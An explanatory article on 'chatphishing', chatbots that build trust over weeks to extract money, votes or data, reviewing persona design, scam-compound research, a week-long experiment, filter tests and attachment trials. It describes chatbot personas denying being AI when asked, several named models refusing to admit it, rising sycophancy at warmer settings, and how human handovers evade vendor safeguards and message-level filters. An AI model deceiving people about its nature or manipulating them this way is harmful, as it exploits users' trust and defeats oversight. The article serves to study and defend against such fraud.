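# Chatphishing: chatbots that win trust over time in order to persuade

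## What chatphishing is and why people began to worry about it

Chatphishing is the use of a chatbot to win a person's trust through conversation and then exploit it, usually for money, votes or a cause. In an invented example, Marta, a retired nurse, joins an online group that opposes the closure of her local hospital. An account called Dee replies to her first post and mentions a mother who spent her last months on one of the hospital's wards. For five weeks they exchange messages most evenings about the campaign, Marta's bad knee and a councillor they both dislike. In the sixth week, Dee sends a link to a legal fund and mentions which council candidate "our side" is backing. Dee is a chatbot run by a political consultant, who is using the same software to message four thousand other people. A few hundred of them want the hospital closed, and the chatbot messages them under another name,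 as someone who agrees with them.

No single message in that exchange would have looked odd to Marta, and the request came from somebody she had known for a month. Ordinary phishing is fraud that relies on one email to trick someone into handing over a password or a payment, and people can learn to recognize such emails.

Dee lied to Marta about being human and about being on her side. Chatphishing often involves both lies but requires neither. A chatbot that openly presents itself as software can also build trust that its operator then uses for something the user never agreed to.

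### Neighbouring terms

Usage is unsettled, and several similar words mean different things. Chatfishing, with an f, means letting a chatbot write one's messages on a dating app without telling the other person. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes people who paste a match's messages into ChatGPT and ask for a reply, and "wingman" apps such as Rizz and YourMove AI that suggest responses to screenshots. In a survey by the dating company Match and researchers at the Kinsey Institute, 26 percent of single Americans said they used AI to enhance their dating, more than four times the share a year earlier. That figure covers far more than chatfishing, since "enhance" could mean polishing a profile. Nobody has yet shown that chatfishers get more dates. The main difference from chatphishing is that a chatfisher is a real person who generally hopes to go on a date, and the deception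 is about who wrote the messages.

Security firms also write "chat phishing", in two words, for something much quicker. Phriendly Phishing's *Chat Phishing* uses it for scammers who impersonate a colleague, the IT department or a senior manager on a workplace messaging tool and ask for a click or a login. This is a growing problem in its own right. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that collaboration tools produced 42 percent of the phishing alerts in its own product in the first four months of 2026, up from 30 percent in the four months before. But the attacker in these cases borrows trust that the victim already has in the helpdesk, and a human may well be typing. (The similar-sounding "ChatGPhish", which eWeek covered, is different again: hidden text on a web page causes ChatGPT to display phishing links when a user asks for a summary.)

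Companion chatbots, which people use as a friend or partner while knowing that they are machines, are the hardest to separate from chatphishing. Users often become attached without planning to. Scientific American cites an MIT Media Lab analysis of the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where many members had started out wanting help with writing or some practical problem and ended up with pet names and goodnight texts. Such a bond becomes chatphishing only when an operator uses it to extract something. HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people* examines one version of this, chatbots deliberately built to draw out more personal information than users would normally give. The users know they are talking to software but don't know its purpose.

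### How a chatbot keeps up a relationship

Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes as models that learn from hundreds of billions of words, often more, to predict patterns in how people use language. Much of that text is people talking to each other, in forum threads, interviews, film scripts, and advice columns. A model that can predict how such exchanges continue can also produce the next line of one. It can console, tease, change the subject after an awkward moment, or complain about a referee, because the training text contains many examples of each.

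The model has no particular identity until the operator gives it one, using written instructions that the program places before every conversation and the other person never sees. This invented identity, including its history and manner, is called a persona. Dee's instructions might run to a page, saying that she is 58, a widowed former school cook who types in lower case, dislikes the council leader and takes a few minutes to answer. They can also include an aim and a timetable, such as not mentioning the legal fund before the sixth week. With different instructions, the same model writes as a young farmer with the opposite politics.

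The model typically retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the program has to supply its memory. Each time Marta writes, the program sends the model the instructions, the recent messages and her new one, and the model continues the text. After some weeks the full history becomes too long or too expensive to send, so the program usually has the model write a summary and saves it: knee operation on the 14th, not speaking to her sister, worried about the gas bill. On the 15th the program sends those notes back to the model, and Dee asks how the operation went, which makes Dee seem to Marta like a friend who remembers.

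*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists retaining information about the user among the features that can make a model more persuasive. It also gives reasons to treat persuasion by generative AI as a new kind of risk. Unlike a leaflet, the system can adjust its approach to each reply in real time. Over a long exchange, it can influence someone in steps too small to notice. And no human reviews most of these conversations, so nobody is in a position to notice the gradual influence.

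Chatbots also lower the cost of winning someone's trust. A human con artist can manage only so many relationships at once, and so has reason to choose targets who look rich. Romance-baiting, a fraud that builds an emotional bond over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, already relies on typed conversation, and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which a chatbot kept up such a conversation for a week. An operator who pays for computation instead of wages can afford to befriend people who have only two hundred dollars to lose, or who have no money but can vote. For political uses, the lower cost matters more than any gain in eloquence, because it was never worth paying a worker to spend six weeks of evenings winning a single vote.

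Chatphishing depends largely on people not recognizing the machine, and in general they can't easily do so, at least from text alone. Scientific American reports a 2025 experiment in which judges chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time, then chose which was human. They picked the model 73 percent of the time. Researchers at the University of Sydney reviewed the experimental literature and concluded more broadly that the latest chatbots match or exceed most people as communicators. Short tests like the GPT-4.5 experiment don't settle whether a chatbot can keep up a persona for six weeks, when it has many more chances to contradict itself and may be asked to meet in person.

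### Why belonging matters

Most people can't check most of what they believe. Marta can't audit the hospital's accounts or work out whether the legal fund's case has merit, so she judges the person telling her instead. That is sensible when her time is limited, but it means that anyone who can seem trustworthy gets a hearing that a stranger would not.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) opens by quoting a comment from the blogger Benquo that makes a strong form of this argument. Benquo suggested that most people may already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability". People in such a world would dismiss clever reasoning and instead judge whether the speaker seems friendly, using signs of group membership that are hard to fake.

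A sign of belonging is useful evidence only if it is hard to fake. For a long time, talking like a member was fairly hard for outsiders, because it took years in a church to learn which hymns people groan at, and time in a party branch to learn which old leadership contest still causes arguments. LLMs are trained on forums where members discuss these things, and can produce the in-jokes on request. Signs that require physical presence or a third party, such as turning up to the meeting or having a mutual friend vouch for you, are still hard to fake, but people online often do without both.

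Similarity may also increase trust directly. El-Sayed and colleagues draw on the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like, and that perceived similarity makes liking more likely. The researchers hypothesise that a model that pretends to share a user's interests will gain trust faster. Their 2024 hypothesis extended findings about humans to machines, and they acknowledge that the field did not know how far people would come to see an AI as sharing their interests. A chatbot that poses as a human avoids this problem, because the target believes they share those interests with another person.

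Group membership also makes it harder to measure whether a chatbot has persuaded someone. People profess some beliefs mainly to show that they belong to a group. Someone may repeat a party's line about a stolen election because that is what members do, without ever acting on it. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) suspected that such beliefs are easier to change than the ones that guide action, and also less consequential. So a chatbot that passes as a member might quickly change what people say to fellow members without changing what they do. Researchers would struggle to tell whether this had happened if they only asked for opinions straight after the chat.

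### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. Some writers use the word only for fair means, and others extend it to threats. El-Sayed and colleagues take a middle position, separating persuasion from coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. They divide persuasion into two forms.

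Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. On their definition, manipulative output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and must be likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. Deception, which means planting false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. A chatbot that exploits someone's fear of loneliness to keep them online may manipulate them without saying anything untrue.

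The definition of manipulative output leaves out intent, which older definitions include. The philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors, for example, had described manipulation as intentional and covert. The newer definition depends only on what the output is likely to do and how, which makes it easier to apply to software because nobody has to decide whether a language model intends anything.

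The distinction also separates two kinds of harm. If a chatbot talks someone into a ruinous investment, the harm is in the outcome, and honest arguments can lead to the same outcome. If the chatbot persuades by exploiting a weakness, the process is harmful whatever the result, because it bypasses the person's own judgement. On this view, Marta has a complaint against Dee even if the legal fund is genuine and wins its case.

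El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Chatphishing makes this problem worse. Every argument Dee gives about the hospital might be accurate and checkable, but Dee has misrepresented who is speaking, which affects how much checking Marta thinks she needs to do. Because trust makes good and bad arguments alike more persuasive, El-Sayed and colleagues find some inherent risk in any system that builds rapport. Such a system, they argue, tends to suggest feelings and a bond that it can't have. That seems right for personas like Dee, but it is less clear for a companion chatbot whose user understands what it is and likes it anyway.

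### The early argument

People began to set out the worry in detail before chatbots worked well. Daniel Kokotajlo published *Persuasion Tools* in November 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model to write long passages that many readers took for human work. The essay, which is labelled "speculation", appears on the site of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the long-run dangers of AI. It considers several technologies, including recommendation feeds, software that coaches a human persuader, and drugs. In a short entry on chatbots, Kokotajlo imagined companies running chatbots with millions of daily users and continually tuning them for engagement, as Microsoft did with its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice. Someone could then retrain the same chatbots to promote a government or an ideology. By then, users would already have a relationship with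 the chatbot, which the company had built for commercial reasons.

He expected such tools to improve because they would have more data. Many persuasive strategies work only on particular people at particular moments, and a system with access to millions of conversations can find out which, while a human persuader gets too few attempts. In his example, the software has learned that people of a certain type get flustered when someone challenges their reasons for denying that machines could be conscious. If it then responds sympathetically and drops the subject, half of them accept an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise (the numbers are invented). The delay matters because the strategy requires a chatbot that the person will still be talking to a week later.

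The essay also describes something close to chatphishing. Kokotajlo observed that tricking people over the phone works surprisingly well, while phishing is far cheaper but far less effective. He could imagine a program that tricked people nearly as well as a human does and cost almost as little as spam.

Even so, he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, so that the public's ability to sort truth from falsehood would get somewhat worse without collapsing. He gave about a 5 percent chance that the problem would turn out to be more important than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He was more concerned that ideologies with better tools would hold their members more tightly and spread faster, leaving fewer but stronger ideologies.

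Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, took up the question in 2021 and gave relationships a much bigger role. She began by arguing that persuasion mostly doesn't work. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and studies of propaganda tended to find that it shifted vote share by one or two percentage points. Barnes also argued that evolution would have selected against people whom untrusted strangers could easily manipulate, so there shouldn't be easy tricks left to find.

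She argued that these failures all involved little personal time. A television campaign gets a few minutes a week, while a friend or spouse gets years and probably has far more influence. AI could remove this limit on time without being any more eloquent than a person. Her benchmark for a "companion bot" was therefore modest. After some months of free use, there would be an even chance that the person had an emotional bond with the persona and that it affected their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Unlike a partner's opinions, the persona's would be controlled by somebody else.

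She thought the training would be easy to arrange. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people chatting with a system and then reporting their views, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. She also guessed that standard tactics, sympathy and a convincing show of group membership persuade most people more than careful argument does, and that language models are well suited to all three. In one of her scenarios for ten years ahead, developers tune charming personas to talk like members of a particular in-group. Users seek these personas out for fun and become more entrenched in views they already hold. For example, a virtual preacher helps one user keep the faith, and an anti-racism coach tells another when to call out friends.

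If that happened widely, ideological groups would lose fewer members and pass on their doctrines with fewer errors, and the groups that pushed hardest to spread their views would gain the most. People who feared other groups' chatbots would then have a reason to let their children talk only to approved ones. The most extreme outcomes Barnes described were stable authoritarian rule and communities so closed to each other that they could no longer cooperate.

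She was not confident in any of this. She saw a 30 percent chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could make the companion bot feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her figures "very made-up numbers". She rated the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the more standard danger from misaligned AI. She noted that people who worry about declining public reason have usually been wrong, and that social media probably did not increase polarisation. She also saw a technical obstacle. A developer can easily ask people what they think straight after a chat, but their answers are a poor guide to what they will believe or do months later.

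Barnes's case relies heavily on the comparison with a spouse, which is weaker than it looks. Couples agree partly because people choose partners who already agree with them, and she admitted that good data on the influence of partners were hard to get. Her evolutionary argument applies only to parties people don't trust. If it is correct, advertising fails because the audience is wary, and extra hours of contact achieve little unless they make the audience less wary. Her case therefore depends mostly on whether a machine can earn trust.

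So the worry depends on three claims, and some can be true while others are false. The first is that chatbots can win people's trust over time. The second is that this trust makes chatbots more persuasive. A person can be fond of a chatbot, or of a friend, without changing how they vote. The third is that real operators use such chatbots on large numbers of people outside experiments and change what they believe or do. Researchers can test the first two claims in a laboratory. To test the third, someone has to find these operations and then measure whether they changed people's beliefs or behavior.

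## A week-long test of a chatbot posing as a human friend

The most direct test of whether a chatbot can win someone's trust over time comes from research on romance-baiting scams. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel, Yisroel Mirsky and five co-authors interviewed people who had worked in these scams, then ran an experiment in which volunteers texted for a week with a chatbot they believed was a person. The paper appeared at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2026. The interviews show why a scam company might want a chatbot and which part of the job it would take over.

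### The work inside a scam compound

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work, and traffickers had forced most of them into it. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and spoke only to those who were physically safe. So the interviews are better evidence of how compounds organise the work than of how common any one practice is.

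The researchers divide the fraud into three stages, which they call the hook, the line and the sinker. In the hook, workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have reached a wrong number. Within a few exchanges they try to learn the target's age, job, family background and investment experience, and they drop people who have little money, seldom reply or stay suspicious. In the line, which lasts weeks or months, the worker messages every day, asks about lunch and sleep, and plays someone wealthy and self-made who knows about investing. In the sinker, a senior colleague takes over and introduces a fake cryptocurrency platform. Victims see small gains at first and can often withdraw them, which makes the platform look real. Then the scammers press for much larger sums and invent fees and system errors when the victim asks for the money back.

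One victim's account shows how the line stage prepares for the sinker. The victim had long refused to invest and had told the scammer plainly that it looked risky. Instead of arguing, the scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort, and later asked for help managing his own account. He then began talking about the two of them moving to the same city. The victim's doubts were sound and the scammer never answered them, but they mattered less and less as the relationship grew.

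The team identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. They mapped the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using insiders' accounts, floorplans sketched by trafficking victims, and figures confirmed by personnel staff. In that division, 87 percent of the staff, or roughly 260 people, worked on the hook and the line. The rest handled the sinker, money laundering, technology and general management. The paper's abstract presents 87 percent as the share for scam labour in general, but one division is not enough evidence for that. There is better evidence for the broader pattern, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers from one role to another.

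Most of that division's payroll therefore went to friendly, scripted, typed conversation. Because a different person already takes over for the sinker, a company could replace the earlier workers with software without changing how it takes the money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly as a writing aid. Workers used it to change the tone of a rough draft, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, or suggest replies to a victim's latest messages. A minority described trials in which one worker used the model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a scam in which software ran the whole line stage.

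The insiders said the main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. In the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, Greenberg (2026) reports another reason from the researchers: compounds also ransom some of their workers. One interviewee got out of Myanmar after their family paid $40,000. A ransom that large may exceed what the compound spends on the worker, which would make the worker cheaper than any chatbot.

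### The experiment

The interviews did not establish whether a chatbot could do the line stage, so the researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks to test this. Four took part in a pilot. Of the 32 who enrolled in the main study, 10 withdrew and 22 finished.

The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online. They asked each participant to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They presented both partners as people, but one was an LLM agent, a language model inside a larger program that controls when it sends messages and what information it keeps. The chats were text only. Each partner played someone of the opposite gender to the participant, but the researchers kept all the conversations platonic.

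The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training over two days. Greenberg's article calls the human partner an expert in romance scams, but the paper doesn't support this. The human partners and the agent had similar invented personas and followed a seven-day plan that the researchers drew from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized each day's chat in notes for the following days, much as in the example of Dee. The agent denied being an AI when participants asked.

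On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, a stand-in for a scammer's request to install a fake investment platform. Participants then rated both partners from 1 to 5 on several established trust questionnaires. The chatbot averaged 3.78 and the human 3.31, according to Greenberg.

| What participants rated | Example of a statement | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|
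| Emotional trust | I could confide in this partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Our chats helped me feel less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliability | This partner would keep a promise | 0.076 |
| Trust online | I felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall score | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The chatbot also scored higher on reliability and on trust online, but those differences were not significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05.

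The chatbot's lead was clearest on statements about feeling heard. One participant called it a very good listener, and another described its company as "almost addictive". Participants also sent it between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages. The evidence on reliability is weaker. Reliability is closer to what a fraudster needs, because a person who hands over savings has to believe that the other party will keep their word.

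The researchers report as their main result that 46 percent of the 22 participants (about 10 people) installed the chatbot's app, while 18 percent (about 4) installed the human's.

The paper calls this difference significant but reports no test for it. Because the same people received both requests, its significance depends on how many complied with both. If all four people who did what the human asked also did what the chatbot asked, McNemar's exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of 0.03. If even one of the four turned the chatbot down, the p-value rises to 0.07 or more. The difference of six people may be real, but it is close to what chance could produce.

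### Weighing the comparison

The two partners also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the chatbot asked participants to try a productivity app that its persona claimed to have helped improve. Greenberg reports that the researchers wanted to keep participants from noticing that both partners were asking for the same thing. That is a reasonable worry, but people may well be more willing to look at a friend's work than to download a game that somebody likes. Because the researchers didn't swap the apps for half of the participants, the effect of the partner on compliance can't be separated from the effect of the request. This problem affects the trust scores much less, which makes them the stronger result.

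Real scam workers get weeks of training and months of practice, and they work under threat of violence. The researchers acknowledge that their staff probably did worse than a real syndicate would, and they call their result a conservative estimate. It is conservative only about what human scammers can achieve. It may overstate the chatbot's advantage over them, because a weak human opponent makes the chatbot look better. But a scam compound worker handles dozens of conversations at once and may be a worse listener than a university employee with a few. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

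The number of messages could also explain part of the gap in trust. A program can always reply, and a partner who replies more will often seem to care more. This makes the result weaker evidence that the model is better at conversation than a person, though it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to automate a scam, since constant availability is one reason to automate.

Ten participants, nearly a third of those who enrolled, didn't finish. The researchers attributed the withdrawals to lack of time or interest and found no sign of harm. Each participant was paired with both the chatbot and the human, so the withdrawals don't automatically favour either one. They probably do inflate both compliance rates, because the people who stayed for the week were those who enjoyed chatting, or at least didn't mind it. Counting all ten as refusals would lower compliance to about 31 percent for the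 chatbot and 13 percent for the human.

The setting made trust easier in other ways. Participants knew that a university had arranged the contact, and the apps came from the official Apple and Google stores. The researchers had told them to keep chatting every day, so the experiment did not test the hook, the stage when most targets stop replying. Installing a free app also risks far less than sending money, and the researchers say that their 46 percent figure does not predict financial losses. Romance and real payments are central to the actual fraud, but the researchers could not have tested them ethically.

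They also argue that some of the bias is in the opposite direction. People at a university are probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, so a chatbot that fools them might do better with other people. This is plausible, though people who are familiar with technology aren't necessarily wary of a friendly stranger.

A week-long test can be informative about a fraud that takes months, because the chatbot only has to build enough trust for a human to take over. Some real operations allow even less time for that. A scam centre in Myanmar gave a worker four days for each target, according to AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation with the documentary series FRONTLINE.

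The experiment gives the clearest evidence on whether people notice that they are talking to a chatbot. By Greenberg's account, only one participant worked it out without help. Some participants had brief doubts, usually because the chatbot seemed to know so much, and a few asked it outright. It also made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time, but people accepted ordinary excuses for these.

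Yet when the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias: people who learn that there was a machine reinterpret oddities they had explained away. That may be part of it, but 91 percent accuracy suggests that the clues were there all along. Participants had no reason to look for them, because they had signed up to meet two people. Someone who already suspects a chatbot might be considerably better at noticing them.

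### Why the filters found nothing

The researchers tested three filters that AI companies offer for scanning messages for harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they generated 250 artificial ones with GPT-4.1. Each covered a week of the hook and line stages, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on romance-baiting checked a random 40 percent of the chats for realism. If a filter flagged any message, the researchers counted the whole conversation as flagged.

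None of the filters identified any of the 250 conversations as a scam. Llama Guard flagged 5, Perspective 4 and OpenAI's filter 47, but the researchers read the flagged conversations and judged every flag to be a mistake. In one case, the filter had classed a joke about finding someone's awkwardness endearing as harassment. The paper therefore reports a detection rate of zero.

The filters missed these messages because each one is harmless by itself. Most people who ask whether someone slept well mean it kindly. The question becomes part of a fraud because of the sender's purpose and what comes three weeks later, and neither is in the message. Llama Guard did catch 98 percent of artificial tax scams and 76 percent of e-commerce scams, in which strangers openly make threats or demand refunds. The other two filters caught none of those either, since they were designed mainly to find abusive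 language.

OpenAI's filter flagged 47 romance-baiting conversations but only one of 250 ordinary chats. This difference may be more useful than the researchers acknowledge, because even mistaken flags could help a company decide which accounts to review if they occur mostly in scams. But the difference may also just reflect the length of the conversations, since a week-long conversation gives a filter hundreds of chances to make an error.

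The researchers propose software that follows a whole conversation and looks for a pattern, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. In a follow-up paper, *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) again conclude that message-by-message detection is not enough, and recommend that people confirm identities through a separate channel. Monitoring whole conversations can still fail if a human takes over for the sinker, because the AI company may see weeks of pleasant chat and never the request for money. Mirsky told WIRED that such a handover "completely bypasses any vendor safeguards".

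A chatbot that admitted to being one would spoil the deception early. The researchers gave the agent's persona to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each model five direct questions, 20 times per question. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. Greenberg reports that the results with newer models in 2026 were mixed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did when the other party objected that it was unethical to deceive people with AI. When the other party simply asked whether it was a bot, GPT-5.5 admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude Opus 5 never did.

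Anthropic replied that the experiment had used a model it no longer offers, that it had since added new fraud detection, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 percent of simulated romance scams. The researchers answered that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the pitch for a fake investment, while they are concerned about the friendly conversation before the pitch. If so, the figure could be accurate, but a scammer who used the model only for the friendly conversation would still avoid most of that protection.

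### Automation in real scam operations

Evidence from 2026 shows real operations moving beyond using ChatGPT as a writing aid, though unevenly. The worker in the AP investigation, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, was a man from southern India whom traffickers had taken to Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out list some 50,000 targets from at least 17 countries in a single month. At that rate, most can have received little more than an opening message.

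Koorimannil worked with specialised software built on AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini. According to AP, such programs translate between dozens of languages, generate automatic replies, help to invent characters and track how much each employee does. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs estimates that the scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, but nobody knows how much they would have made without them. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings. A person still sits at each desk, but the software writes part of the conversation and helps one worker handle far more people.

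The AI companies' own reports mostly describe something similar. OpenAI (2025) found that scammers and other banned users were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI also reports that it later banned a network that very likely came from Cambodia and was probably based in or around the city of Poipet. The network used OpenAI's models to create personas, translate messages to targets and help with daily business. In another case, a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. According to the Reuters report *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), ChatGPT wrote advertisements and promotional text for the fake dating service. That made the fraud easier to run, but it is very different from a chatbot befriending the victims.

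The known case closest to the experiment is a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among the operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. More than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. In most scam compounds, workers use AI to write better messages. In this network, according to iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), the AI ran the conversations and people stepped in briefly to make the persona seem authentic.

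So at least one real operation has handed most of the talking to software, which none of the insiders had described. This may not be common, since Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. The figure of 25,000 counts everyone who interacted with a persona, and many of them may have lost nothing.

Victims' reports can't easily fill this gap. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyzed messaging scams that people had described on Reddit and found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that depend on the target replying. ChatGPT became widely available in the same period, but the researchers couldn't distinguish text by humans from text by LLMs, so they couldn't estimate how much LLMs had contributed to the rise.

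The cost barrier that the insiders named may be falling. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents attempt whole romance scams in an artificial online environment and compared the cost with that of human labour in scam centres. Very small models weren't capable enough to run a scam alone. The leading commercial models were, but their safeguards stopped them. Medium-sized open-source models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring them, cut the cost by more than 90 percent.

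The agents didn't work reliably. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that, across 190 runs with 19 models, the agent got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer 21 times. All 21 runs used open-source models. Scammers lose little when a run fails, so a low success rate may not deter them. The runs were simulated, though, and sending a request is much easier than getting a real person to pay. A company that hands the final step to a human only needs an agent that can keep up a friendship, and commercial safeguards have looked much weaker at preventing that.

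Cheaper automation would also make these operations harder to find. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that investigators learn much of what they know from the compounds, which are large and conspicuous because they house and guard so many people. A chatbot operation could fit in a two-bedroom apartment. It might, however, spare people from being trafficked into the work.

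## What weeks of contact with a chatbot do to attachment and trust

The week-long WhatsApp experiment did not show whether the bond would have kept growing, or whether participants installed the app because of the bond or for some other reason. To find out, researchers have to vary how close a chatbot tries to get to people, and follow those people for longer. One large team has done this for attachment, but there is much less evidence on persuasion. Nearly all the participants in this research knew they were talking to software, so they were more like users of a companion chatbot than like Marta.

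### A dial for friendliness

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

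The chatbots all ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, but they differed in how hard they tried to befriend the user. The researchers controlled this by changing the model's internal activity. They didn't use written instructions, as an operator would to set a persona, because users can get a model to abandon its instructions by asking it to behave differently.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers before it picks the next word. The team assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a reserved reply to the same message. They then trained a steering vector, an extra list of numbers that made the friendly replies more likely when added at a particular layer and the reserved replies more likely when subtracted. The altered model replaces its state h at that layer with h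 + λv, where v is the vector and λ sets its strength and direction. The trials used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1. At the friendlier settings, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences it couldn't have had, confided more about itself over time and showed an interest in the user.

Each participant was randomly assigned a setting, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not receive notes on their earlier chats.

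Turning up the warmth dial also made the model more sycophantic, or likely to tell users what they want to hear. In tests before the trials, its rate of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, a slightly wider range than participants used. People who grew attached to a friendly version may therefore have been enjoying its agreement as much as its friendliness.

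### Liking fell while attachment grew

Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every chat. Over the month, they rated the friendly versions (the two positive settings) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold versions (the two negative ones), but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as ratings fell for the friendly versions and rose for the cold ones at about the same rate.

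Once a week, participants also rated statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Users of the friendly versions scored 6 points higher on this measure of separation distress. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all the settings, and somewhat faster with friendlier chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of steadily growing attachment than the weekly average suggests, because people can be sad that something is ending without having become more attached to it.

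The effect on users' wish to return is clearer. At the end of the month, users of the friendly versions rated their chances of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than users of the cold versions did, after adjusting for their initial answers. In the other trial, a single session made no detectable difference a month later.

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes keep wanting a drug or a bet that they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues see a mild version of this pattern in chatbot use. Human friendships also lose their novelty, but in healthy ones the bond deepens as the two people get to know each other. In the trial, users' feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. It fell faster with the friendly versions, though these still scored 10 points higher on average.

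When the researchers sorted participants by their individual trends, 23 percent liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder about parting from it. The researchers estimate that one extra person would fit this "dependency" profile for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. They estimate one extra person for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a friendly version instead of politics with a cold one. The label overstates the evidence because the main analysis used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely changed could fit the profile.

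Ratings like these depend on what people will admit to feeling about a machine. So at the end of the study, the researchers announced that they would shut down the servers, and let each participant either leave at once or stay longer, unpaid, to say goodbye. Forty-four percent said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a trial with a single session, although participants weren't randomly assigned between the two trials. People weren't clearly more likely to say goodbye to the friendly chatbots, since many also said goodbye to the coldest one.

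Attachment, engagement, the sense that the chatbot was a friend, and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The researchers compare this drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Someone who knows they are talking to a machine may be put off when it describes experiences only a person could have. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored about 0.28 on the same scale, a little over halfway from the unaltered Llama to the setting people became most attached to.

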